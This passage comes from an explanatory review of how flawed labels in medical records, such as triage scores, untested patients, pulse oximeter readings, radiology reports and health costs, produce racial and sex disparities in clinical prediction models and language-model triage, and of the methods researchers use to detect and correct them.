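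Two findings suggest that clinicians' discretion played a role. The disparities were smaller among children with more abnormal heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen, whose condition left less room for judgement. They were also significant among children with public insurance but not among those with private insurance. It is harder to explain through discretion why Black children who lived near the hospital were more likely to be admitted than similar White children, while those who lived far away were less likely. The study has no independent measure of which children needed admission, so it can't show whether doctors admitted too few Black children or too many White children.

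Coggan and colleagues then trained a model to predict admission from the information available at each point in a visit, including the triage score. The label was the doctors' decision. The model scored 0.92 at the start of a visit and 0.97 at the end (guessing would score 0.5). The triage score was its most important input.

The researchers used SHAP values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each input, to see how the model used the score. A non-urgent score lowered the predicted chance of admission more for Black and Hispanic children than for White children, while an urgent score raised it more for White children. The model had reproduced the pattern in the hospital's decisions, where children with the same score were treated differently by race and ethnicity.

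A hospital that used such predictions to reserve beds could reserve fewer for Black and Hispanic children with a given score. Coggan and colleagues did not test this. Their SHAP comparison used 1,000 randomly chosen points from visits at one hospital. It shows that the model weighted the score differently but does not measure how many children would receive a worse decision.

### How language models respond to a patient's description

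Many recent triage experiments use large language models, which learn mainly from general text and can suggest an urgency level without training on a hospital's scores. Researchers give a model two versions of a case that differ in one detail about the patient and check whether its answer changes.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested teams of models on 120 real cases from a US emergency department. They wrote versions of each case that were identical except for the patient's race. Five copies of a model rated a case independently, then discussed it for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers. The researchers tried five model families and four patterns of communication, such as a chain or a group in which every copy saw all the others' answers.

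The Black version of a case received a more urgent rating on average in all 20 combinations. The average gap was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of an ESI level. A gap of 0.05 would result if changing the race moved one patient in 20 by a full level. The Black version was rated more urgent on average in 57 of the 60 runs, and the gap was exactly zero in the other three.

Discussion did not remove the gap. For every model, at least one communication pattern left the gap at least as large as in the independent answers. The copies could correct a member that disagreed with the rest, but they could not detect a tendency they all shared. In one case, three copies gave the Black version a more urgent level than the White version, and two gave both versions the same level. After one round of discussion, those two agreed with the majority.

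Accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. In the 60 cases used for this comparison, single models matched the hospital's recorded urgency level 35% to 44% of the time. The average error for the Black and White versions never differed by more than 0.044 of a level. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so a more urgent rating for the Black version was often closer to the recorded level. The recorded level was itself a triage judgement, so matching it does not show that the patient received the right priority.

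The researchers also tried several remedies:

| Change | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Telling the final step to be fair | Little change |
| Removing race from what the final step reads | Little change |
| Asking every copy to correct its own bias | Larger in 17 of 20 combinations |
| Removing race before any copy sees the case | None left, by design |

Removing race only at the final step did not remove the difference, because the earlier answers already contained it as ordinary numbers. Removing race from the start worked because the versions of the patient differed only in race. Real records contain other clues to race, so this would be less reliable in a hospital. Wang, Wang and Yang also gave each copy a different racial version of the same patient. When all the copies had access to one another's answers, this cut the gap between copies given the Black version and copies given the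 White version by at least 67%. When the copies worked in a chain, it widened the gap for three of the five models.

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an experiment that judged triage choices by which patient later deteriorated, a better test of who should have gone first. Philip Jarrett and colleagues used records from two academic hospitals to pair patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked three language models to choose which patient to prioritise, then added one detail to the record of the patient who deteriorated. Without that detail, the models chose correctly at a rate well above chance.

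Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that a note that the patient often visited the emergency department switched the models' choice away from the sicker patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The full experiment ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail, and the effects varied considerably between models.

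Stigmatising wording did more damage than neutral wording, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This difference cannot all be attributed to tone, because the published examples also differ in content. One compares a patient with opioid use disorder on maintenance therapy with a patient described as "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A clinician would treat these as different medical situations, although current heroin use is not a good reason to make a patient wait.

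Jarrett and colleagues found no consistent harm from adding race, language or insurance status, which is compatible with the results of Wang, Wang and Yang. If mentioning that a patient is Black makes a model slightly more likely to rate the case as urgent, adding that detail to the description of the patient who later deteriorated would tend to help the model choose correctly.

Sex can have much larger effects in particular cases. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same account of persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent young men to the emergency room in 96.7% of trials and young women in 6.7%. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash also sent fewer women, but the difference disappeared for patients aged 65. The models tended to diagnose the young women with a pressure disorder that is more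 common in women of childbearing age and recommend an ordinary appointment. For men, they included a brain tumour or similar growth among the possible causes.

Wong tested only one set of symptoms, and the direction of the bias varies. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swapped the patient's gender in emergency cases and found that all five models changed their ratings more often than the 5% allowed for random variation. DeepSeek-V3.1 under-rated the female version about twice as often as the male version. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of cases, with a weak tilt in the other direction, which suggests that the model is unstable more than strongly biased.

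### What it would take to trace a gap to the label

These experiments show that language models respond to how a record describes a patient, but not that they learned to do so from a flawed label. The race results count against the idea that the models simply learned nurses' bias, since the Kaiser Permanente audit found that nurses under-rated Black patients' urgency more often, while the models in *Disparity Laundering* rated Black patients as more urgent. Wong's result could plausibly come from medical text about who gets which disease, without any triage score.

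To show convincingly that a model learned a gap from nurses' scores, researchers need to know what labels it was trained on. They could first check whether the scores contain a gap between patient groups by comparing them with something closer to need, such as whether the patient later required life-saving treatment. They could then train two otherwise identical copies of the model, one on the nurses' scores and one on the measure closer to need, and run the same paired cases through both. If the model's gap came from the nurses' scores, it should be smaller in the second copy. It should also be larger in models trained on scores from hospitals where the nurses' own gap is larger.

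Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) did part of this test in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*. They trained a language model to reproduce the scores nurses recorded at Bordeaux University Hospital, using a dataset of more than 140,000 admissions. The model's agreement with those scores was within the range that other studies report between human experts. The researchers then swapped the patient's sex throughout each record and compared the predictions.

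The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to receive a less urgent score, and 2.2 points more likely in US records. Guerra-Adames and colleagues consider the average difference, about 0.01 of a level in Bordeaux, too small to matter clinically for any individual patient. Changing only the sex field, whether from male to female or the reverse, made predictions less urgent on balance, while changing only the wording of the notes made predictions more urgent in both directions. The consistent gap between the female and male versions appeared mainly when the researchers changed both.

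The gap disappeared when the researchers retrained the model on records without references to sex, so it had depended on explicit mentions of sex. It also varied with whether the nurse and patient were the same sex, which they take as a sign that the model had learned stable patterns in the recorded decisions. This is better evidence of a link to the label than a swap test on a commercial chatbot. But the model was trained on general text before it was trained on triage scores, and removing sex from the records would hide a bias learned from either. Running the same pairs through the model before its triage training would help separate the two sources, as would retraining it on scores that clinicians assigned without knowing the patient's sex.

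Commercial language models are harder to study this way because outside researchers rarely have the training data or the intermediate versions. Their developers could run the paired cases after each stage of training and record when the gap appears. If it appeared only after training on people's ratings of the model's answers, those ratings would be the labels to examine.

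## Studies of patient records: missed tests and late diagnoses as labels

Nurses give every emergency patient an urgency score, but patients get a blood test or scan only if a clinician orders one. Developers who build labels from test results often count untested patients as healthy.

### How an untested patient becomes a healthy one

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common example. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) point out in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that many sepsis models define the condition partly by laboratory tests, so a patient without those tests cannot count as a case. Developers could exclude untested patients, but the model might then work only for the small share of patients whom clinicians already test.

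The label follows a simple rule, in which 1 means yes and 0 means no:

recorded label = true state × tested

A sick patient who has the test gets 1 × 1 = 1. A sick patient who doesn't have it gets 1 × 0 = 0, the same label as a healthy person. (The rule assumes that the test is never wrong.)

Suppose that two groups each contain 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a serious infection, and that clinicians test group A more readily.

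| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the infection | 100 | 100 |
| Patients tested | 500 | 250 |
| Infections found | 90 | 70 |
| Infected patients stored as healthy | 10 | 30 |
| Recorded infection rate | 9% | 7% |
| Share of tests that are positive | 18% | 28% |

As with the two screening districts, a model trained on these labels would learn a difference in risk that doesn't exist. Risk estimates from the tested patients alone would be 18% and 28%, far too high for the groups as a whole because clinicians mostly tested people who looked ill. Still, the higher share of positive tests in group B suggests that clinicians wanted stronger signs of infection before testing someone in that group, although a different mix of patients could have the same effect.

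The researchers who audited the cost algorithm in 2019 could replace costs with a label closer to need. Chang and colleagues note that this remedy is less useful here, because the label already describes the right condition but some patients have no test result.

### When unequal testing harms a model

Clinicians may test one group less often because fewer of its members are ill. Chang and colleagues call any difference in testing rates "disparate censorship" and use "undertesting" only for lower testing rates at the same level of risk. They work out when undertesting makes a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another, or rank one group's sick patients too low relative to the other group's healthy patients.

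| How the groups differ | Effect of undertesting on the ranking |
|---|---|
| They don't differ in their inputs or in what the inputs imply about disease | No gap, because the model cannot tell the groups apart |
| One group has riskier inputs on average | A gap if clinicians undertest the higher-risk group and miss cases, but none if they undertest the lower-risk group |
| The same inputs imply different risks in each group | A gap if clinicians look for the wrong signs in one group, but none if they look for the right signs and only set a higher bar |

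Heart attacks illustrate the last row, since women's symptoms can differ from men's. If clinicians test only women who have the symptoms typical of men, they will miss other women at high risk, and the model will learn that those women are at low risk. If clinicians look for the right symptoms in women but wait until they are more severe, the women at highest risk will still be the most likely to be tested, so the model can still rank women by risk.

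Simulations with ten inputs agreed with the theory. As the researchers raised the threshold for testing the higher-risk group, the gap in ranking accuracy between the two groups grew. When they raised it for the lower-risk group instead, accuracy in the two groups never differed by more than 0.01 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), even when clinicians missed nearly all of that group's cases. The higher-risk group has most of the cases, so missing them reduces accuracy more.

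The result for lower-risk groups offers limited reassurance because it covers only how the model ranks patients. A model can rank everyone correctly and still greatly underestimate the risks of an undertested group, so a hospital that treats everyone above a fixed risk could leave some of them untreated. The proofs also assume that the inputs perfectly separate sick from healthy people and that clinicians apply a sharp cut-off. Chang and colleagues say it is unclear how closely real hospitals fit these assumptions.

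They did find unequal testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a set of records from a Boston hospital that researchers often use to train models. Across about 418,000 admissions, Black patients were significantly less likely than White patients to receive each of seven common tests, out of nine examined, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. This doesn't prove undertesting, because the comparison did not match patients by risk.

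### Estimating the missing results

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, proposed a way to train on such records without treating untested patients as healthy. Their method, Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM), has four steps:

1. Train a disease model on the tested patients alone.
2. Train a second model to predict the probability that a clinician would test a patient, given the patient's inputs and group.
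3. Give each tested patient the actual result as a label, and each untested patient the disease model's current estimate, such as 0.3.
4. Retrain the disease model on these labels, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

In step 4, the model minimises the sum over all patients of

L(q, p) + q × L(recorded label, p × t)

Here q is the label from step 3, p is the new estimate of the patient's risk, t is the predicted probability of a test, and L is a standard penalty for a mismatch. The first term keeps the estimate close to the label. The second applies the rule "true state × tested" to probabilities. An untested patient has a recorded label of 0, so this term lowers the estimate, and lowers it more if a test was likely. Estimates therefore fall more in groups that clinicians test readily, which counteracts the bias in those groups' favour. If a patient had no chance of a test,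 the term has no effect, because the data contain no information about such patients.

In one simulation, clinicians tested a quarter of people, and tested the healthier group twice as often as the sicker one. The table shows ranking accuracy, on the same scale as before, for different relationships between inputs and disease.

| Training method | Median accuracy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Untested people counted as healthy | 0.657 | Not given |
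| Tested people only | 0.815 | 0.623 |
| DCEM | 0.787 | 0.768 |

DCEM was thus more dependable than training on tested people, but usually a little less accurate. It also had the smallest median gap between the groups' accuracy curves, at 0.030 compared with 0.034 for the next best method. When clinicians tested the sicker group more often, DCEM no longer clearly narrowed the gap more than the alternatives did.

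The researchers also tried DCEM on the records of 5,301 hospital patients, using a sepsis label. About 90% of these patients had had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded labels as the truth and hid some of them by simulating biased testing. DCEM's median accuracy was 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next best method and 0.633 for a model trained on the complete labels. Three of the eight alternatives had a smaller gap between Black and White patients than DCEM. This is a weak test of the method, since even the model trained on complete labels did little better than guessing.

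DCEM assumes that tested and untested patients with the same inputs are equally likely to have the disease. But a clinician may order a test because a patient looks grey or confused, and the record may not mention it. Untested patients would then be healthier than tested patients with the same inputs, and step 3 would overestimate their risk. The method also assumes that a patient's group affects the disease only through the inputs. Chang and Wiens simulated the testing decisions in both experiments, so how well DCEM corrects for real clinicians' decisions remains unknown.

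### Blood tests from everyone, compared with their records

Researchers can measure what records miss if they have test results from people no clinician had chosen to test. UK Biobank, a research project that enrolled about 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, took blood from every participant. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used these samples as a reference measure for 186,449 participants with linked family doctor records.

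The researchers looked for blood test results beyond the usual diagnostic thresholds for diabetes, chronic kidney disease and anaemia. They then checked whether each person already had a diagnosis or relevant prescription on record and, if not, how long one took to appear.

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with a value in the disease range | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
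| Share with no record of the condition | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of those with a record within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Share with a record within a year of a first abnormal result at their doctor's | 81% | 37% | 38% |

A lack of testing explains only part of the delay. Family doctors later retested at least 85% of the people without a record. Among those who never got one, 70% of people with a kidney value in the disease range and 42% of those with an anaemic value had at least one abnormal result at their doctor's. If the label is a diagnosis code, the earlier rule therefore needs another factor:

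recorded label = true state × tested × coded

A missing code is not always a mistake, because a doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline value needs no diagnosis. Anaemia was more likely to be recorded within five years when it was severe (54%) than when it was very mild (23%). Some values also return to normal. Among 452 people who still had no record of anaemia when UK Biobank measured them again in 2012 and 2013, only 26% were still in the anaemic range.

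The delay also affects models meant to predict future disease. Of the people whose first diabetes record appeared in the year after enrolment, 48% already had diabetic-range blood sugar when they enrolled. A developer who used that record as a label for new diabetes would often be predicting when a doctor recognised an existing condition.

Whether a diagnosis was recorded depended heavily on contact with care. Among participants with diabetic-range blood sugar, 99% of those whose doctor had tested it in the previous year had a record of diabetes, compared with 39% of the others. Some of those tests must have been check-ups for people already diagnosed, but the pattern also appeared in people without a recorded diagnosis at enrolment. Among those with low kidney function, 60% of the people who had a kidney test in the previous year were diagnosed within five years, compared with 48% of the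 rest.

The differences by deprivation and ethnicity varied between conditions:

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| On record at enrolment: most / least deprived fifth | 81% / 80% | 69% / 66% | 45% / 34% |
| On record at enrolment: non-white / white | 78% / 82% | 79% / 67% | 57% / 36% |
| Recorded within five years: most / least deprived fifth | 83% / 76% | 60% / 49% | 36% / 25% |
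| Recorded within five years: non-white / white | 75% / 82% | Too few people | 44% / 30% |

Of the five-year differences, only those for anaemia were statistically significant after the researchers allowed for multiple comparisons. Like the nursing homes' reports of pressure ulcers, they contradict the expectation that records are worse for disadvantaged patients. If anaemia were equally common in white and non-white participants, the records at enrolment would make it look about 1.6 times as common in the non-white group. A developer who assumed the usual direction of bias and raised the predicted risk for non-white patients would make the error worse, so the direction has to be measured for each condition.

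Differences in severity did not explain the anaemia results. Removing codes for inherited blood disorders such as sickle-cell disease, which are more common in non-white people, reduced the five-year gap by ethnicity only from 14 to 11 percentage points. Jeong and colleagues could not establish the cause. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and less deprived than the general population, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

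The researchers then trained models to choose which people without a record to test. Decision-tree models trained on existing diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with disease-range values than the same kind of model trained on the blood results. Testing the models against later diagnoses could also mislead. Of the decision-tree models for anaemia, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who were anaemic at enrolment.

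Standard statistical corrections for missing diagnoses assume that every case has the same chance of being recorded. In these data, that chance ranged from 20% to 98% for diabetes, depending on the person's age, use of care and other characteristics. Jeong and colleagues tried a correction that allowed for this variation, using blood results from a random tenth of the training participants. Training a model directly on those blood results worked about as well for diabetes and kidney disease and better for anaemia. The simpler method may be enough for a developer who can afford to test a small random sample.

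HbA1c, the measure of blood sugar used here, tends to be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same actual blood sugar. Among participants with no record of diabetes, 2.6% of non-white people and 0.7% of white people had a diabetic-range value. Jeong and colleagues caution that part of this difference may come from the test.

### When the instrument misreads: pulse oximeters

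A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen from how much red and infrared light passes through a finger. Skin pigment also affects the light, and the device tends to read too high in people with darker skin. A blood sample from an artery gives the true level, but drawing one is slower and more invasive.

Suppose a developer labels patients as having low oxygen if their oximeter reading falls below 90%. A patient whose true level is 87% but whose reading is 92% will get the label "adequate oxygen". A developer can see when an untested patient has no result, but nothing in this patient's record shows that the plausible reading is wrong.

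In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians, reports that among the study's patients with readings of 92% to 96%, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. Rountree, Parikh and Mukherjee (2026) cite higher rates from the same study, 18% and 6%, in *Data (in)equities in data science*. In both sets of figures, low oxygen that the oximeter missed is about three times as common in Black patients as in white patients.

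A similar difference appears when researchers group people by skin tone, which race only roughly indicates. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) defines hidden low oxygen as a device reading of at least 90% when a blood test shows an arterial level below 90%. This occurred in 6.6% of observations from people with light skin, 6.2% with medium skin and 18.9% with dark skin. Average agreement between the device and the blood test was still acceptable.

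Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' oximeter readings would not correct the racial bias. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found that oximeters read 2.6 percentage points too high on average in Black patients and 1.7 points too high across all patients. The racial difference grew at lower readings, where accuracy matters most. Readings are also more erratic in Black patients. In *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans, a recent close match between the oximeter and a blood test was a less reliable sign that later readings would be accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Calibrating the device once for each patient may therefore not be enough either.

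Rountree and colleagues simulated how the error could affect treatment and health, using synthetic patients with oximeter errors similar to those in the 2020 study. The simulation gave oxygen to anyone whose reading was below a threshold. Among patients with low oxygen, 24% of Black patients went untreated, compared with 7% of white patients. Because the same rule applied to everyone, the oximeter errors caused the whole difference.

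They then added a second bias by making clinicians less likely to treat Black patients than white patients with the same reading, and looked at how many patients ended up on a ventilator.

| Sources of bias | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians only | 8.4% | 5.8% |
| Clinicians and oximeter | 13.4% | 5.9% |

The oximeter error raised the rate by five percentage points in Black patients but hardly changed it in white patients. A model trained to predict who receives oxygen would learn both biases, because its label would depend on the device and on the clinicians' decisions.

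These results depend on assumptions about the size of each bias and the benefit of oxygen, and do not measure harm to real patients. The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* concluded that undetected low oxygen is likely more common in Black patients, but that there is too little evidence to draw firm conclusions about differences in clinical harm. The few studies available suggest that Black patients with undetected low oxygen may receive worse treatment than white patients with the same condition.

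Hospitals can measure the device's error in patients who have both an oximeter reading and an arterial blood test. But clinicians choose who gets the blood test, and in the Boston records they ordered it less often for Black patients. Unequal testing can therefore affect the oximeter's reference measure too.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Few hospitals can pay radiologists to label hundreds of thousands of X-rays for research, so software usually extracts the labels from radiologists' written reports. An image label can therefore be wrong because the radiologist missed something or because the software extracted the wrong finding from the report.

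Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public collections totaling 707,626 chest X-rays. They measured how often a model reported "no finding" for a patient whose label showed disease. In the largest collection, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those with Medicaid insurance. It often happened even more to patients who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In one of the other collections, the models missed disease more often in men and in patients over 80, though the comparison included few X-rays from patients over 80.

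The models were less likely to make the opposite error in these groups, predicting disease in a patient labeled "no finding". Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were selectively missing disease in these groups, since random noise would have increased both kinds of error. They suspected that the labels already reflected doctors' tendency to underdiagnose the same patients and that the models amplified it.

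*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) argued in reply that the experiment could not establish this, because the training and test images came from the same collections and would contain the same label errors. Suppose 100 patients in a group are ill but the labels mark 20 of them as healthy. A model that copies the labels will get a perfect score, while one that correctly detects all 100 illnesses will appear to make 20 mistakes.

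In this example, the accurate model would seem to find too much disease in the underdiagnosed group, the opposite of what the 2021 study reported. A second objection from Bernhardt and colleagues fits the results better. The study used one cut-off for all patients, although the groups differed in how often they were healthy. In one collection, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had "no finding", compared with 14% to 21% of younger women, depending on race. A model will therefore tend to give younger women higher "no finding" scores. A shared cut-off will then miss more disease among them and raise fewer false alarms, even if every label is correct.

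Later work supports this explanation in part. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) found that at a fixed cut-off their model missed disease more often in Black patients than in White patients, but its ranking accuracy and calibration did not differ significantly between the two groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) also attributes such differences to the shared cut-off. But as the formal account showed, calibration on the label can't rule out label bias, and these labels are poor. Zhang and colleagues cite checks of the labelling software against radiologists, using a score that combines missed cases with false alarms and is 100% when perfect. For "no finding", the software scored 54.3% on one collection and 76.9% on another.

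*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) compared eight radiologists' readings of X-rays from 500 patients and found that their disagreements did not fall disproportionately on any group. The paper concludes from this that label noise is probably not a major source of the bias. But comparing the readings would not reveal an error that all eight radiologists made, such as overlooking the same signs in women.

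The best evidence of a fault in a model comes from *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested a model that had learned from X-rays and their written reports without separate disease labels. The study compared the model's errors on 666 images with those of three board-certified radiologists, using reference labels from other radiologists. The model was about as accurate overall, but its rates of missed disease differed more between groups than the radiologists' did for all three conditions in the main comparison. Errors by labelling software can't explain this result, because radiologists supplied the reference labels.

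The study still doesn't show where the model acquired the bias. Radiologists may have left findings out of the written reports the model learned from, and Yang and colleagues also used a single cut-off for each condition. The model could infer patients' race from the images much better than radiologists, so it had the information it needed to treat groups differently. The study used only 666 images, so some comparisons rest on few patients.

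Therefore, neither the labels nor the models have been shown to be the only cause of the missed disease. To separate their effects, researchers would need to train and test models with labels that don't depend on the original reports, such as later CT scans or confirmed diagnoses. They would also need to obtain these labels for patients whether or not a doctor had suspected disease, because otherwise unequal testing would affect the new labels too.

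## Experiments that change what the model is trained to predict

The chest X-ray studies could not separate faults in the labels from faults in the models. A more direct test keeps the patients and the training method the same and changes only the label, so any systematic difference between the resulting models must come from the label. The 2019 audit did this using health costs and chronic conditions as the labels. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues used a similar approach on knee X-rays, and other researchers have since reanalysed the cost data.

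### Training on patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Black people in the United States report more knee pain than white people whose X-rays show equally severe osteoarthritis, a disease that breaks down the joint. Factors outside the knee, such as stress, may make the pain worse. The knee may also have damage that the usual way of reading X-rays misses. Psychological and social support may help with the first cause, and physiotherapy, medicines or surgery with the second.

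Radiologists commonly grade the damage from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. *Algorithms Can Fight Bias*, Obermeyer's slides on the study, traces the scale to 1957 and to research on coal miners in Lancashire, England. A model trained to match radiologists' grades would miss whatever the grades miss. Obermeyer, who worked on the study, describes the choice of label as one between learning from the radiologist and listening to the patient.

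Pierson and colleagues used X-rays of 4,172 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The participants had also answered a questionnaire about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening the leg, which was scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The researchers trained a neural network on 2,877 of the participants to predict this score from the X-ray alone, and tested it on the other 1,295. During training, the network also predicted the radiologists' grade and 18 other features of the X-ray, which steered it towards medically meaningful patterns.

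The researchers then measured the gap in pain between Black participants and everyone else, nearly all of whom were white. They measured it again among people with the same grade from radiologists and among people with the same score from the network. They did the same for people with lower incomes and people without a college degree.

| Gap in pain (points) | Race | Income | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
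| No adjustment | 10.6 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Same radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Same network score | 6.1 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

The grade explained 9% of the racial gap and the network's score explained 43%, or 4.7 times as much (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). Both were weak predictors of an individual's pain. The score accounted for 16% of the variation in pain between knees, and the grade accounted for 10%.

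The researchers compared the network with the radiologists rather than with a second network trained on the grades, so the label was not the only thing that changed. But in a separate check, a network of the same design reproduced the grades closely, so it would probably have explained little more of the gap than the radiologists did.

### Whether the network found damage in the knee

Obermeyer reasons that if pain is predictable from an image of the knee, the pain is in the knee. This doesn't quite follow, because an X-ray also contains information that has nothing to do with damage. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes a later study of the same X-ray collection in which models "predicted" whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The models relied on clues such as differences in X-ray equipment between clinics, and when the researchers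 blocked one clue, the models used another.

The patient's race is the most worrying clue. If a network can tell from an X-ray that a patient is Black, and has learned that Black patients report more pain, it will predict more pain for them. Comparing people with the same prediction will then show a smaller racial gap in pain, even if the network has found no extra damage.

The score still predicted pain after Pierson and colleagues adjusted for race, income and education. It also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial, income and education group. These results show that the score contains information beyond race, but race could still account for part of the 43%.

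In another, more informative experiment, they trained a network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still explained about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The difference could come from signs of damage that are more common in Black patients, or from the network's ability to recognise race. A fifth is therefore a more cautious estimate of how much of the gap the X-rays explain than 43% is.

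Clues about the clinic are unlikely to account for the whole result. When the researchers tested networks on patients from a recruitment site left out of training, the score explained 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade. But the researchers could not identify which features of the knee the network used. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, also object that the study offers no causal explanation for locating the pain in the knee.

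Independent evidence is limited. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) predicted pain from the X-rays of 17,157 other patients. Their models were off by an average of about 2 points on a 0-to-10 scale, with similar errors across racial groups. The researchers did not test whether the predictions explained a racial gap, and pain scores in their data differed little between groups. Clinicians had recorded the scores within a week of an X-ray, so the data probably leave out many people who had pain but did not get care.

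The choice of measure could affect who gets a knee replacement. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that made a knee eligible for surgery if it had severe pain and severe damage. They first defined severe damage by the radiologists' grade, then by the network's score, keeping the total number of severely damaged knees the same. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% with the grade to 22% with the score. They call this analysis speculative because they did not observe how surgeons made decisions or whether the newly eligible patients would have recovered well.

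### The cost data with a different label

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the synthetic copy of the 2019 audit's data to train two models of the same type on the same inputs, one to predict costs and the other to predict the number of active chronic conditions. They then converted both models' outputs and the original commercial score into a predicted number of conditions, to compare all three with the recorded number.

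The table shows how the average prediction error differed between groups. A negative number means the predictions were too low for the first group relative to the second.

| Prediction | Black compared with White patients | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial score | −0.65 | +0.11 |
| Model trained on costs | About −0.60 | +0.73 |
| Model trained on conditions | −0.13 | None detected |

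Changing the label narrowed the gap between Black and White patients by 0.47 conditions (95% interval 0.35 to 0.58), a large change given that the average patient had only 1.35 active conditions. The last column shows that the model trained on costs also exaggerated women's illness relative to men's, so a biased label can harm one group and favour another in the same data. An audit of race alone would not have found this.

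To find which patients accounted for the gap, Modenesi and colleagues also sorted patients into "pockets" with similar medical histories, giving most weight to the parts of the history that best predict illness. Across all patients, the commercial score's average prediction was close to the average in the records (1.35 conditions versus 1.36). But its predictions were 0.78 conditions too low in a pocket of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too high in the four healthier pockets.

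The pocket with high blood pressure contained 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients'. Part of the racial gap therefore arose because the score underestimated how ill the sickest patients of both races were, and a larger share of Black patients were very ill. The rest came from differences between Black and White patients in the same pocket. Among those with high blood pressure, the predictions fell short by 0.61 conditions more for Black patients than for White patients. A hospital could correct the underestimate by raising the predictions for everyone in that pocket, but the racial gap within the pocket would remain. The model trained to predict conditions had no detectable racial gap in any pocket.

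As in the manufacturer's own test, the comparison somewhat favours the new label, because the researchers also judged the models by recorded conditions. The results describe the synthetic data, not the original patients. The kitchen-sink study and Mhasawade and colleagues used the same synthetic data, so the agreement between these analyses is not replication in different hospitals.

### Several proxies for one hidden state

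Developers can use several proxy labels instead of choosing one. In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) treated health as a hidden quantity that affects several recorded ones. They used eight proxies from the synthetic data: total costs, avoidable costs, the number of active chronic conditions, and five measurements (blood pressure, HbA1c, cholesterol, and blood tests for anaemia and kidney failure).

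In simplified form, their model describes each proxy as

proxy = a × health + d × group + error

Here a is how strongly the proxy reflects health, and d is how much the proxy differs between racial groups at the same level of health. A second equation predicts health from the previous year's records. The model estimates both equations together, and its prediction of health becomes the risk score. The basic version sets d to zero for every proxy.

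The researchers first tried to correct a score trained on costs alone by including race during training, then setting it to the same value for every patient when calculating the scores. Black patients still had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, although the gap narrowed slightly. When they replaced costs with the hidden health variable, the gap almost disappeared.

They then allowed d to differ from zero for one proxy at a time. At the same estimated level of health, White patients' costs were about 22% higher than Black patients'. Avoidable costs differed much less, which supports the 2019 researchers' view that avoidable costs are a better target than total costs. Adding these differences to the model did not make the risk scores fairer.

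The method works because independent errors in different proxies tend to cancel out. If a doctor misses one patient's diabetes, the patient's HbA1c will still be high. But errors that affect all the proxies in the same direction will not cancel, so the model could still rate people as healthy because they rarely see doctors. Including measurements taken from everyone, as in UK Biobank, would help more than adding proxies from bills and diagnosis codes.

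### Scoring cases against written criteria

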